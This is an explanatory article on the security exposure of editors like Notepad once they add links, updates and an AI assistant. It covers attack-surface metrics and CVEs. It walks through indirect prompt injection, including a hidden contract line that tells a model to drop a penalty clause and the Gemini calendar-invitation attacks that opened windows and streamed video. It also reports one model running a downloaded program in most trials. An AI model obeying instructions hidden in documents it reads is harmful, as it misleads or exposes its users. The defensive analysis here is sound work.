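# Security risks when offline software gains network access and an AI assistant

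## What changes when an offline program goes online and gains an assistant

An offline program works only with what is already on the computer. An offline text editor, for example, opens a file, shows its characters and writes them back to the disk when the user saves. Notepad, the text editor that comes with Windows, worked this way for decades. Microsoft has been rebuilding it since 2021, and it now shows formatted text with clickable links, updates itself through Microsoft's app store and passes text to a language model for rewriting. Many spreadsheets, code editors and note-taking programs have changed in similar ways.

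Network access and an AI assistant each enlarge the program's attack surface, the set of ways an attacker can send data into the program or get data out of it. The surface consists of entry points, the functions that bring in outside data, and exit points, the functions that send data out. A function that opens a file is an entry point, and one that uploads a file is an exit point. Security reviewers look hardest at trust boundaries, where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. An email attachment crosses a trust boundary when it reaches an editor that runs with all of its user's permissions.

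### Who can attack an offline editor

To attack an editor with no network features, someone must either already have access to the computer or get a harmful file to a person who does and wait for them to open it.

The second route exists even in editors that handle only text. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-52858* describes a flaw in Vim, a widely used command-line editor. When a user opens a crafted Python file and asks Vim to complete a word, Vim runs code from a package stored beside the file. *MAD Bugs* describes how, in 2026, staff at the security company Calif asked the AI model Claude to look for a flaw that could be triggered just by opening a file. Claude found one in Vim and then another in Emacs, also a text editor.

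Calif calls its finding remote code execution, which means that an attacker elsewhere can run commands of their choice on the victim's computer. Red Hat describes its own Vim case as the work of a "local attacker". The labels are more compatible than they seem, because "remote" refers to where the attacker is and "local" to how the attack arrives. *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ1*, part of a guide to severity ratings from the US vulnerability coordination centre CERT/CC, uses the value "Local" for both an intruder at the keyboard and a stranger who tricks a user into opening a malicious document. An advisory that lists an attack as "Local" may therefore describe one carried out from elsewhere.

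A CVE, such as CVE-2026-52858, is the public identifier of a known vulnerability, which vendors, scanners and administrators can all use to refer to the same flaw. CVSS, maintained by FIRST, an association of incident response teams, rates severity from 0 to 10. Its base score depends on properties of the flaw that stay the same over time and across users, and organisations can adjust it to their own circumstances. Other things being equal, a flaw that anyone can reach over the internet scores higher than one that needs a file opened on the machine, so the same programming mistake can become more severe when a program goes online.

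Once an attacker's code is running, it can do less if the program is in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the files, programs and network addresses a process can reach. If an editor's sandbox allows access only to the open document, hostile code in that document cannot read the user's saved passwords. Without a sandbox, the code can usually read whatever the user can.

### Adding one feature at a time

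In a plain editor, a web address is only text. If the editor makes the address clickable, a click sends it to the operating system, which starts the protocol handler, the program assigned to that kind of link (such as https: or file:). Anyone who writes a document the user opens can then reach any handler on the machine if the user clicks a link in it. The editor should check the kind of link before passing it on. Notepad lacked a sufficient check, which led to CVE-2026-20841, the flaw described in Help Net Security's *Windows Notepad Markdown feature opens door to RCE (CVE-2026-20841)* (2026).

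A program with web previews fetches an image or page as soon as a document appears, without waiting for a click. It sometimes does this through an embedded browser, which is a web page viewer built into another program. Whoever runs the server named in the document can then send content into the editor. The document's author can name any server, and the request alone discloses the user's network address and the time of reading. If an attacker can get private text added to the end of an image's address, the fetch also delivers that text to the attacker's server. This is data exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of private data to an attacker. It is called zero-click because the victim only has to open the document. Egress control, meaning rules on which outside addresses a program may send data to, would stop the request.

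An automatic updater lets the publisher replace the program's code. Anyone who takes over the publisher's update server and signing keys can do the same. So can anyone who alters the download in transit, if the updater fails to verify the signature.

According to Microsoft's support page, Notepad's AI features require an account because the cloud service behind them must authenticate the user and count AI credits. Signing in leaves a token on the machine, a secret that stands in for the user's password. An attacker who compromises the editor could then steal this token as well as the user's files. With the token, the attacker could act as the user on that service, and perhaps elsewhere in the account, depending on what the token covers.

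The program then gains an assistant, which is a language model together with the code that feeds it content and carries out its requests. Notepad's subscription version sends selected text to an online service in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and shows the reply. The function that drafts new text also uses the surrounding context, so the model may receive more than the highlighted words. Microsoft says it stores neither the text nor the reply after processing, but the text has still left the computer.

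The assistant also gives anyone who writes a document a new way to attack the program's users. Prompt injection is text in content the assistant reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions, and it is "indirect" when it arrives in a file, email or web page. For example, a supplier could hide a line in a contract telling any model to leave the penalty clause out of its summary. A user who selects the contract and asks for a summary may then get one without the clause. Running the model on the user's own computer avoids sending the contract to the cloud but doesn't prevent this attack, because the local model also reads the hidden line.

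In Notepad the damage is limited to misleading text, which the user can discard. That limit disappears if the assistant can make tool calls, which are requests that the program carries out, such as reading a file or running a command. Anyone who wrote something the assistant reads can then try to reach whatever the tools can access. Microsoft's announcements describe no tool calls in Notepad, but the company wants to move Windows in that direction. ITPro's *Microsoft is rolling back 'unnecessary' Copilot features on Windows* (2026) quotes the head of Windows, Pavan Davuluri, describing the system as "evolving into an agentic OS".

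### Notepad from 2021 to 2026

Microsoft releases Notepad features first to Windows Insiders, people who sign up to test early versions, and later to everyone. Most of the dates below are for the Insider releases.

- 7 December 2021: Microsoft, in *Redesigned Notepad for Windows 11 begins rolling out to Windows Insiders* (2021), announces dark mode, multi-level undo and a new find and replace. None of these needs a network.
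- 6 November 2024: Rewrite, the first AI writing feature, appears in Microsoft's *New AI experiences for Paint and Notepad begin rolling out* (2024). It offers three new versions of a selected passage and requires a Microsoft account.
- Early March 2025: Rewrite reaches ordinary users. Windows Latest (2025), a news site, noticed the release while Microsoft's support documentation still listed the feature as for Insiders only.
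- 13 March 2025: Microsoft's *Snipping Tool and Notepad app updates begin rolling out to Windows Insiders* (2025) adds Summarize, along with a list of recently opened files.
- 22 May 2025: Write, which drafts new text from a prompt, follows in Microsoft's *Paint, Snipping Tool, and Notepad updates with new features begin rolling out* (2025).
- 30 May 2025: Markdown arrives, a way of marking headings, lists and links with ordinary punctuation. Grochocki (2025), in *Text Formatting in Notepad begin rolling out to Windows Insiders*, lists hyperlinks among the new options and notes that users can switch formatting off. By 2 July Windows Latest (2025) had found it in the ordinary release.
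- 17 September 2025: owners of Copilot+ PCs, Microsoft's category of computers built to run AI models, get a model that works on the device. Subscribers can switch between it and the cloud, according to Microsoft's *Paint, Snipping Tool, and Notepad app updates begin rolling out* (2025).
- 21 November 2025: Grochocki (2025), in *Notepad update begins rolling out to Windows Insiders*, announces tables, and AI results that appear word by word.
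- 21 January 2026: strikethrough and nested lists join the Markdown options in Microsoft's *Notepad and Paint updates begin rolling out to Windows Insiders* (2026).
- 20 March 2026: Davuluri promises fewer "unnecessary Copilot entry points", Notepad's included, in Microsoft's *Our commitment to Windows quality* (2026). Copilot is Microsoft's brand for its AI features.
- 9 April 2026: the Copilot name disappears from test version 11.2512.28.0, as reported in Windows Latest's *Microsoft removes the Copilot branding throughout Notepad* (2026). The menu is now called "writing tools".
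- 1 May 2026: Microsoft's *Windows quality update* (2026) confirms the new label and dates its gradual release to the preceding month.

According to Windows Latest's *Microsoft is adding image support to Notepad on Windows 11* (February 2026), Microsoft was testing images in Notepad internally and planned to turn them on by default. Markdown can link to an image on the disk or on a web server. If Notepad loaded images from web servers automatically, it would gain the web preview described above.

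Microsoft dropped the Copilot name from Notepad in 2026 but kept the features. Windows Latest tried the new menu on an ordinary PC and found the same tools for generating and rewriting text. Windows Central's *Microsoft finally begins removing Copilot from Notepad on Windows 11* reports that Microsoft also removed the references to AI from Notepad's settings and that the switch for these tools is now under "Advanced features". An administrator who audits programs by looking for "Copilot" or "AI" in their menus will miss this assistant.

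Microsoft's posts are also inconsistent about whether people must sign in to use the AI features locally. In September 2025 the company wrote that people who had not signed in could use the local model. In its November and January posts, it told users to sign in for Write, Rewrite and Summarize, with no exception for local use. Anyone who needs the AI features without an account should test them on the installed version.

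### What users get in return

The largest benefit of going online is probably faster security fixes. Help Net Security noted that because Notepad comes through the Microsoft Store, users with automatic updates on received the fix for the link flaw without doing anything. Vim's maintainers immediately fixed the flaw that Calif reported, in version 9.2.0272, but Calif still had to urge everybody to upgrade. An offline program keeps the flaws it was installed with until a person or a package manager updates it. The drawback is that automatic updates also deliver new features, such as the renamed AI menu that reached Windows Latest's PC.

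Links and formatting make a file more useful to the next reader. A page of project notes can include working links and a table and still be stored as plain text. The assistant can shorten a long document or fix the tone of a letter without the user switching to another program, and on a Copilot+ PC it can do so without sending the text off the device. Microsoft warns that it has tested these features mainly in English.

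### Why a language model has no firm line between instructions and data

Older attacks also disguise instructions as data. In SQL injection, a website builds a database command by joining its own text to something a visitor typed. If the visitor types the right punctuation, the database treats the rest of the entry as part of the command. Programmers can fix this parsing bug with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never interprets the text as a command. A tester can confirm that the fix has been applied everywhere.

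In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models offer no place to apply such a cure. A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the document as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then estimates p(next token | all tokens so far), the probability of each possible next token given everything before it. Nothing in that expression records who wrote which token. Developers can put markers around the document, but the markers are also tokens in the sequence. Training can make a model give greater weight to the developer's text, which helps, but it creates only a tendency, not a strict rule like the database's.

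His example is a recruiter's program that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so. Blocking known phrases fails because an attacker can keep rewording the sentence. The other defences he lists, such as detecting attempts and labelling the data, make attacks less likely to succeed but don't rule them out. Testers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that succeed. Readers can interpret that rate only if they also know the number of attempts and the safeguards in place.

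*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) draws a less sharp line between old and new flaws. It surveys how language models amplify familiar web flaws, and it groups prompt injection with SQL injection and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs inside someone else's web page. The grouping helps explain what goes wrong, since in each case untrusted input steers the system, but it does not supply a counterpart to the parameterised query. The paper lists adversarial natural-language instructions among the field's unresolved problems. David C is inconsistent about whether the problem is permanent. In his summary he sees "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection, but elsewhere he argues flatly that the risk "can't be mitigated" and that designers can only make attacks less likely and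 less harmful.

David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. If the recruiter's program can only print a score, the hidden sentence can get its author an interview. If the program can also send email and open the applicant database, David C wants its designers to assume that the candidate could do as much harm as someone with direct access to both. He suggests that a language model may be unsuitable if an organisation cannot tolerate that risk.

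## Listing and measuring what the new features expose

A threat model is a written account of what a program protects, who might attack it and how they could reach it. A program that is going online needs two, one for the old version and one for the new. If both use the same headings, the differences between them show what the change exposes.

The table does this for an invented text editor. The old version only opens and saves files. The new one also opens links, shows web previews, updates itself and has an assistant that runs on an online service.

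| | Offline editor | What the connected editor adds |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | The open document and the user's other files | The token for the assistant's service, and the reliability of the assistant's answers |
| Attackers | People with access to the computer, and people who send the user a file | People who run a server the editor contacts, or who take over the update or assistant service |
| Trust boundaries | From a file into the editor | From web and update servers into the editor, from a document into the assistant, and from the assistant's reply into the functions that act on it |
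| Entry points | Open a document, read the settings file beside it | Fetch a preview, download an update, receive the assistant's reply |
| Exit points | Save, export a copy | Open a link, ask for updates, send text to the assistant |
| Channels | None | One connection each for previews, updates and the assistant |
| Stored data | The document, the settings file | The preview cache, the downloaded update, and a file with the assistant's token and past conversations |

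### Filling in the headings

Assets come first because they determine how much harm an attack can do. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on assistants that use tools, lists private data, credentials, the machine itself and the integrity of the assistant's behaviour. The last has no equivalent in an offline editor, so a reviewer who starts from the old threat model can easily omit it. In the supplier's contract example, the user may sign something they would otherwise have questioned, even though no data leaks and no code runs.

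The survey sorts attackers into five classes: outsiders with no special access, people who supply content the assistant reads, people who tamper with components before they reach the user, insiders, and whoever takes over an online service the assistant relies on. The second class matters most for an editor. Someone who writes a web page or a shared document can attack the victim without using the program, or even knowing which program the victim uses.

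Attackers may also know the victim. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), a study of Google's Gemini assistants, gives the examples of a boss or spouse who wants to find out where the user is. A setting that accepts content only from known senders does little to stop such attackers.

Two of the new trust boundaries lie on either side of the language model. Outside text crosses the first to enter the model, and the model's output crosses the second to reach the functions that carry out requests. Reviewers often overlook the second boundary because the developer chose the model and pays for it. In a survey, Dehghantanha treats the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output the program has to check before acting on it. Dehghantanha also lists the model's weights and standing instructions among the parts the developer must protect from tampering. The output checks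 are still necessary with that protection in place, because a model that nobody has tampered with can produce a harmful request after reading a hostile document.

The last four headings come from *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007). In the paper, "methods" are the functions that serve as entry or exit points. A channel is a means of connecting to the program, such as a network socket. Stored data is on the list because an attacker can write to a file that the program reads later. The paper also distinguishes direct entry points, which receive outside data themselves, from indirect ones, which receive it from another function. This distinction matters when an assistant passes what it has read to a tool.

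To find all these in real programs, the group searched C source code for functions that call the standard library's input and output routines. They then ran each program and recorded which connections it opened and which files it used. Both steps undercount, the first because the group had no tool to follow data from one function to the next, and the second because a test run shows only what happens during that run.

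Evidence suggests the second problem is large. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined 6,309 "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that people install into an assistant. Half contained something that could run shell commands, but only 518, about one in twelve of the total, were seen running any in a sandbox. A reviewer should therefore read the code, watch the program run, and merge the lists of what each method finds.

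Skill authors' own descriptions are a poor substitute for listing or measuring what a skill exposes. Of the 6,061 skills whose header Pandey and colleagues could parse, 770 declared which tools they use, and 457 of those understated what the package could do. Metano Labs, where three of the paper's five authors work, built and operates the scanner that produced these figures. When the researchers scanned 89 skills again, 84% got the same verdict.

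An assistant needs a few more inventory entries than an ordinary network feature. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), a proposed security inventory for such systems, has fields for where trusted input ends, what each tool does, which actions need approval, whether the program logs what it retrieves, and whether it can act on outside systems.

### Turning the list into a score

Michael Howard of Microsoft produced an early score of this kind for Windows. He listed 17 features that attackers were likely to use, such as open sockets and enabled guest accounts, and computed a total for each of seven versions. Howard, Pincus and Wing added three more features in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*. With default settings, Windows Server 2003 scored far lower than Windows NT 4.0 or Windows 2000. Turning on IIS, Microsoft's web server, raised Server 2003's score slightly but NT 4.0's sharply.

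That is close to what a reviewer of a connected editor wants, which is a comparison of one product with a network feature off and on. But Howard and colleagues assume that both versions face the same attackers in the same environment. That assumption does not hold when an editor goes online, because strangers who could not reach the old version can reach the new one. The reviewer has to record that change separately in the threat model.

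Manadhata and colleagues replaced the hand-picked features with the full list of methods, channels and data items. Each item contributes its damage potential, d, divided by the effort, e, that an attacker needs to reach it. The attack surface is then three sums:

⟨ Σ d/e over methods, Σ d/e over channels, Σ d/e over data items ⟩

A method's damage potential depends on the privilege it runs with, because an attacker who takes over the method gains that privilege. A channel's damage potential depends on its protocol, and a data item's depends on its type, since a file can hold executable code but a Windows registry entry cannot. The effort an attack takes always depends on the access rights the attacker must first obtain. Whoever does the measuring ranks these levels and gives each one a number.

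The Sasser worm shows why the formula should include effort. The worm exploited a flaw behind an interface that anyone could reach in Windows 2000 and XP. Microsoft had restricted that interface to local administrators in Server 2003, which the worm did not affect.

The group tested the measure on two mail servers, Courier and Cyrus, with about 33,000 and 34,000 lines of relevant code. They gave full administrator privilege a damage value of 5, Cyrus's own service account 4 and an ordinary logged-in user 3. For methods, they scored attacker effort from 1 (no login needed) to 4 (administrator's account needed).

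| Server | Methods | Channels | Data items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | 522.00 | 2.25 | 72.13 |
| Cyrus | 383.60 | 3.25 | 66.50 |

Cyrus scores better on methods and data. Courier scores better on channels because Cyrus opens an extra port where users edit their mail filters. The group does not add the three scores together. They recommend Cyrus for someone mainly worried about an attacker gaining privileges on the machine, and Courier for someone mainly worried about open connections.

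The paper gives Courier's method total as 522.00, which seems to be wrong. Its formula, 56 × 5/1 + 31 × 5/3 + 142 × 3/3, comes to 473.67. Cyrus still has the lower total after this correction.

The choice of weights can distort a comparison more than an arithmetic error can. The group also compared two file transfer (FTP) servers, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, which have similar numbers of entry and exit points. With the original weights, ProFTPD had the smaller surface on methods, at 312.99 against 392.33 for Wu-FTPD. The group then varied the gap between successive privilege levels, and between successive access levels, from 1 to 20. With a privilege gap of 2 and an access gap of 17, ProFTPD still had the smaller surface, at 349.7 against 444.6. With a privilege gap of 17 and an access gap of 6, it had the larger one, at 1,785.3 against 1,672.1. Many of ProFTPD's functions run under a special account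 that can read every file on the server, so its total rises quickly when privilege is weighted more heavily.

The ranking of the mail servers was much less sensitive to the weights. Courier has far more entry and exit points than Cyrus, and it scored higher on methods under almost every choice of weights. A reviewer who uses this measure should try several sets of weights and report any that change the ranking.

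Support for the measure is moderate. In a survey of 20 experienced system administrators, 95% agreed that methods and channels were the right things to count, 85% agreed about data, and 70% accepted the ratio of damage to effort as a sign of how likely attackers are to use a given method, channel or piece of data. In 202 observations from Microsoft's security bulletins, severity ratings tended to be higher when privilege was higher and lower when access was harder. But the researchers had not checked any program's score against real attacks on it.

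### A worked example

The invented editor runs with its user's ordinary privileges, so every method gets a damage value of 3. The four offline methods get an effort value of 3, because an attacker needs access to the computer or a user who opens the wrong file. The six new methods get an effort value of 1, because they exchange data with outside servers. Each channel counts as 1. The document and its settings file count as 1 each, because other people can supply them. The three new data items count as 1/3 each, because an attacker would first need the user's account.

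| Version | Methods | Channels | Data items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 4 × 3/3 = 4 | 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Connected | 4 + 6 × 3/1 = 22 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 + 3 × 1/3 = 3 |
| Connected, without the assistant | 4 + 4 × 3/1 = 16 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 + 2 × 1/3 = 2.67 |

Going online raises the attack surface from ⟨4, 0, 2⟩ to ⟨22, 3, 3⟩. Dropping the assistant removes two methods, one channel and one data item, which lowers it to ⟨16, 2, 2.67⟩. The assistant therefore accounts for 6 of the 18 points that the new methods add. Links, previews and the updater account for the other 12, so dropping only the assistant leaves most of the increase.

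The ratio between the two versions' method scores depends on how much effort a reviewer thinks the offline methods take. Emailing someone a file takes little effort, so a reviewer could reasonably give the offline methods an effort value of 1 as well. That would raise the offline total to 12 and the connected total to 30, and the connected editor would score two and a half times as much as the old one on methods, instead of five and a half times. The difference is 18 points either way, so it is the safer figure to quote.

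### What the total leaves out

The score describes what an attacker could do, and how easily, if a flaw exists. A larger surface does not prove that a program has more bugs, so a reviewer still has to look for them. Manadhata and colleagues write that their measure "does not represent code quality". A careful team could write all six new methods without a flaw, even if carelessness had left a serious hole in the function that opens documents.

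The second omission matters more once a program has an assistant. In the example, the function that receives the assistant's reply and the function that asks for updates are worth 3 points each. The first function's score is the same whether the assistant can only suggest wording or can also delete files, send email and run commands, because the function runs with the same user's privileges in every case.

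A strict reading of the definitions partly fixes this. Each tool counts as an indirect entry point because it receives outside data through the assistant, so the reviewer should add 3 points for each one. But every tool still adds the same amount, regardless of what it makes possible when combined with the others. For example, reading a file and requesting a web address are both routine actions, but an assistant that can do both can send a private file to a stranger.

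### Measures designed for assistants

Several measures published in 2026 are meant to do better. They can be compared on three builds of the invented editor. In the first, the assistant only returns text. In the second, it can also request web addresses, and in the third, it can also read any of the user's files. A good measure should show a clear jump at the third build, where a hidden instruction could make the assistant send out a file that the user never opened in the editor.

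| What the assistant can do | Method total | Risk-weighted tools | Steps from document to tool | Can read any file and send it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return text | 22 | 0 | No path | No |
| Also request web addresses | 25 | 4 | 2 | No |
| Also read any file | 28 | 4 | 2 | Yes |

The risk-weighted count comes from *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026), which scores each tool the model can see at a given step. Read-only tools score 0, tools that make reversible changes score 1, and tools whose actions are irreversible, visible from outside or transfer value score 4. A web request to an outside server scores 4 because it is visible from outside. Reading files adds nothing, so the third build gets the same score as the second. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that a tool that is harmless alone may be dangerous in a sequence, and they leave that problem to future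 work.

The paper's count is still useful for finding tools that the current task does not need, because it applies to each step. For example, an assistant summarising an email does not need the tools that send or delete email. The paper also counts risky tools that are visible before anyone has authorised their use, and a developer can aim to bring that number to zero.

Dehghantanha proposes "privilege-escalation distance", the smallest number of steps from any untrusted input to any privileged action. In the second and third builds, the path runs from document to assistant to tool, which is two steps. Adding more tools doesn't change that distance. In the survey, a longer distance means more barriers, but a step is a barrier only if the program checks something there, so a path through five components that all pass the text along unchecked is no safer than a path through two. A reviewer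 would learn more by drawing the path and marking each place where the program can refuse.

*Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) returns to a sum over entry points, for a system in which several assistants, which it calls agents, can run commands. It multiplies four numbers for each entry point: the probability that an attack succeeds, the share of resources it reaches, the gain in privilege, and how long the opening lasts. Including the share of resources addresses part of the gap, because an entry point that leads to more of the system now scores higher. The probability of success has to come from repeated attack trials, so nobody can calculate the total from a design document. The formula also has no term for what two entry points allow together.

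Their experiments did find that attacks succeeded more often when the system had more agents, which a list of entry points would not show. With the same models, the probability of success rose from 0.24 with one agent to 0.86 with seven agents and a rule that the system acts if any one of them proposes an action. That is close to the 0.85 that 1 − (1 − 0.24)⁷ gives if each agent fails independently. An editor with separate assistants for prose, code and search could have this problem if each can trigger the same command.

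*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) measures how far one assistant's influence extends through others. The method draws an arrow from one assistant to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The pair's permissions must also span enough of the organisation. To measure the span, Parisel arranges the organisation's resources in a tree. Two resources that meet only at the top of the tree are 1/2 apart, two that meet one level down are 1/8 apart, and each further level divides the distance by four. Parisel multiplies the distance by a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2, and the security team decides how large a span must be to count. An assistant's "effective autonomy" includes everything the assistants it can influence are able to do.

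This measure shows nothing for an editor with a single assistant, because the arrows connect only different assistants. It also gives two actions on the same resource a distance of zero, even if one reads and the other deletes. It becomes useful when the editor is used alongside products that have their own assistants. If the editor's assistant can save to a shared folder that a mail assistant reads, a hostile document in the editor might lead the mail assistant to send an email. A review of the editor alone would miss this. Parisel describes the result as a map of exposure, which doesn't prove that data or commands flow along the arrows.

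A simpler approach is to look for dangerous combinations directly. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) argues for this in principle, assessing risk along a path through several skills. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. They defined ten forbidden combinations of abilities, such as reading files and sending data to the network. They found 651 skills that matched none of the ten on their own, which make 211,575 possible pairs. When they combined the abilities in each pair, 22.25% of the pairs matched at least one.

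The researchers checked a sample of 200 of those matches by hand and estimated that 18.2% of all the matches were real risks, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3% to 27.4%. That is about 14,400 real matches that checking one skill at a time cannot find.

Models differ in whether they use a dangerous combination. Wang and colleagues asked three of Anthropic's Claude models to download and run a program. Haiku 4.5 started the task in all 39 trials and completed it in 36, Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control test that changed only the installed skills, compliance was highest with no skills installed, in 17 of 18 trials. The model's behaviour affects how often an attacker reaches what a combination could expose, but a developer may replace the model after the review, so the list of combinations is the safer basis for approval.

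This check is the most useful of the group for a single editor. A reviewer can do it on paper before release, and it is the only one that distinguishes the third build from the second for the right reason. Pandey and colleagues reach a similar view from their 6,309 skills: "The reviewable quantity is the combination, not the count." Of those skills, 628 combined private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, few enough for people to read one by one.

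The check has to cover the whole program, not only the assistant's tools. The editor already passes the open document to the assistant, so the second build can leak that document even though it cannot open other files. If the editor shows web previews inside the assistant's replies, those previews may let the first build send data out too.

### Rating what an attacker could achieve: the Gemini study

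Nassi and colleagues rated outcomes instead of entry points. They described 14 attacks against Gemini on the web, Gemini on phones and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant. Each began with a calendar invitation, an email or a shared document that contained instructions for the assistant. The attack took effect when the user asked about their meetings, messages or files. The attacker needed only the victim's email address and an ordinary computer.

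The attacks spread because Gemini's specialised agents all return their output to one coordinating model. That model takes the user's request and calls on agents for Calendar, Gmail, Google Home and the phone's own functions. Google had isolated each agent's working context and allowed only the coordinator to start another agent. But when the calendar agent listed the user's meetings, the list included the title of the hostile invitation. The coordinator then followed the instructions in the title and started an agent unrelated to the calendar.

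In the researchers' own accounts and homes, an invitation led Gemini to open the windows, switch on a boiler and turn on the lights. On Android phones, the agent for phone functions could also open other applications. The researchers used it to start a Zoom call that streamed the user's video. They also used it to open a web page, which disclosed the user's approximate location, and to send out the titles of the user's meetings in a web address. These attacks extended beyond Gemini by using permissions that the user had given to Zoom and the browser.

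The coordinator could act on the calendar agent's output without a check, so an action that followed from a stranger's text did not need the user's approval. The researchers recommend asking the user to confirm any operation that involves outside data, which would have interrupted these attacks before the window opened or the call began.

The rating method adapts ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for cybersecurity in cars. It rates the impact on money, daily operations, safety and privacy, each on a five-level scale from negligible to critical. The worst of the four ratings becomes the overall rating. For example, opening the windows rates as severe for safety, because a burglar could climb in, and critical for privacy, because someone could photograph the resident, so its overall rating is critical.

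Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3: equipment, expertise, window of opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and what the user has to do. As the paper describes them, most of the attacks score 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2. The average is 2.5, just above the 2.4 needed for "very likely". Here "very likely" means easy to attempt, because none of the six scores measures how often attacks succeed. A table then combines impact and likelihood into a risk rating.

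| Risk rating | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming the user's video, opening windows, stealing emails, a self-spreading worm |
| Very high | Stealing meeting details, phishing |
| High | Abusive messages, switching on the boiler, turning on lights, locating the user |
| Medium | Spam, deleting calendar events, downloading a file |
| Low | Disinformation |

The study rates 73% of the risks as high or critical, but the list has ten of 14 at those levels, which is 71%. The published figure fits 11 of 15, so the researchers probably counted two versions of the Zoom attack separately. They didn't run everything on the list. Someone else had already demonstrated the disinformation attack, and they inferred the worm from the email theft.

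The main finding holds up fairly well even if one disagrees with the scores. Taking a point off any of the six factors lowers most attacks from "very likely" to "likely", but all ten serious outcomes stay at high or above. The result depends mainly on the impact ratings, and few people would dispute that secret video or stolen email is serious.

The study's estimate of the risk that remains after defences is much more fragile. With five defences in place, including separation between agents and checks on their input and output, Nassi and colleagues judge that an attacker would need AI expertise, a cluster of powerful processors, inside knowledge and months of work. The six scores become 1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2. Their average is 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely", so no outcome rates above medium. If one score were a point higher, the average would be 1.33, and video streaming, email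 theft and the other outcomes with critical impact would again be rated high. The researchers chose these scores by judgement and did not test them by attacking a defended system.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Before the paper appeared, Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers meant to detect prompt injection. The 73% therefore describes Gemini before those changes. The lower ratings assume the five defences the researchers proposed, which only partly overlap with those Google says it deployed, so they don't describe Gemini after the changes.

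## Checking what links, previews and local connections can run

The attacks on Gemini worked because a language model followed instructions in a stranger's text. Flaws in ordinary code can also let an attacker run code or get the user's files, even if no model makes a mistake. For example, a link filter may let too much through, or a page viewer may have looser rules than a normal browser. These flaws are easier to test for than prompt injection. A link filter treats the same link the same way every time, so one attempt shows whether it blocks that link.

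### Links: from a text file to a running program

The part of an address before the colon is its scheme, and Windows uses it to choose the protocol handler. Common schemes include https: and mailto:, and many applications add their own when the user installs them.

Cristian Papa and Alasdair Gorniak of Delta Obscura discovered the weakness in Notepad's link check. Skliarenko and Wang (2026), in *CVE-2026-20841*, followed the flaw through the code of Notepad version 11.2508:

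1. Notepad looks at the file's extension. Only .md makes it treat the file as Markdown.
2. It splits the text into small pieces and draws them one by one. For an ordinary Markdown link it shows the label and hides the address, so the reader may see "meeting notes" and nothing else.
3. When the user clicks, a function filters the address and passes it to ShellExecuteExW, a Windows function that opens an address or file with whatever program the machine has set up for it.
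4. Windows starts that program with the user's own permissions.

The check belongs in the third step. Notepad had one, but it let through at least two dangerous schemes. A file: address can point to a program on someone else's computer, which Windows fetches and runs. An ms-appinstaller: address starts the Windows component that installs applications, and it can name a package on the attacker's server. Skliarenko and Wang add that other schemes may be exploitable, depending on which handlers a machine has. Notepad's developers could have written a complete list of schemes to allow, but not a complete list of schemes to refuse, because each user's installed programs add more.

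Microsoft's patch, released in February 2026, allows web links (http: and https:) and links to files on the user's own computer. Local links are useful for project notes that refer to one another, but an attacker who sends a compressed folder can put a program next to the Markdown file and link to it. A reviewer should test whether clicking that link starts the program, and whether Windows first shows its usual warning about downloaded files. A text editor can avoid the problem by opening only document types, or by showing the linked file in its folder without running it.

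The victim had to open the file and click the link, because Notepad calls ShellExecuteExW only in response to a click. Windows doesn't open .md files in Notepad by default, so the victim also had to choose Notepad first. These conditions make an attack less likely, and severity scores account for them, but they are weak protection because people open documents to use them and the link's label conceals its destination.

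Scanning files entering an organisation helps only a little. Skliarenko and Wang considered a detection rule that would flag everything the patch blocks, but expected it to cause a huge number of false alarms. The rule they published flags the two known schemes with remote addresses, and they acknowledge that it may miss attacks. Microsoft listed no workaround, so the remedy is to install the update.

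To test link handling without hostile code, a reviewer can set up a made-up scheme on a spare machine, with a handler that only logs what it receives. The reviewer then creates a document with one link for that scheme and one for each scheme already on the machine, and clicks every link. Only links whose schemes are on the program's allowed list should reach the operating system. The reviewer should then repeat the test with different capitalisation, encoded characters, and both kinds of Markdown link (those that show a label and those that show the address).

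A filter should check the final version of an address, as passed to Windows. Notepad turned doubled backslashes into single ones before calling Windows, so the text in the file could differ from what Windows received. The filter should also cover links in the assistant's replies, since a hostile document can influence those.

### Embedded browsers: five products and three rules

A normal browser is designed on the assumption that any page may be hostile. Its main protection is the same-origin policy, which stops one website's scripts from accessing another website's data. According to the University of Washington, the policy dates to 1995 and applies even when one site is embedded in another. It protects a user who has a dubious page open in one tab and a bank account in the next.

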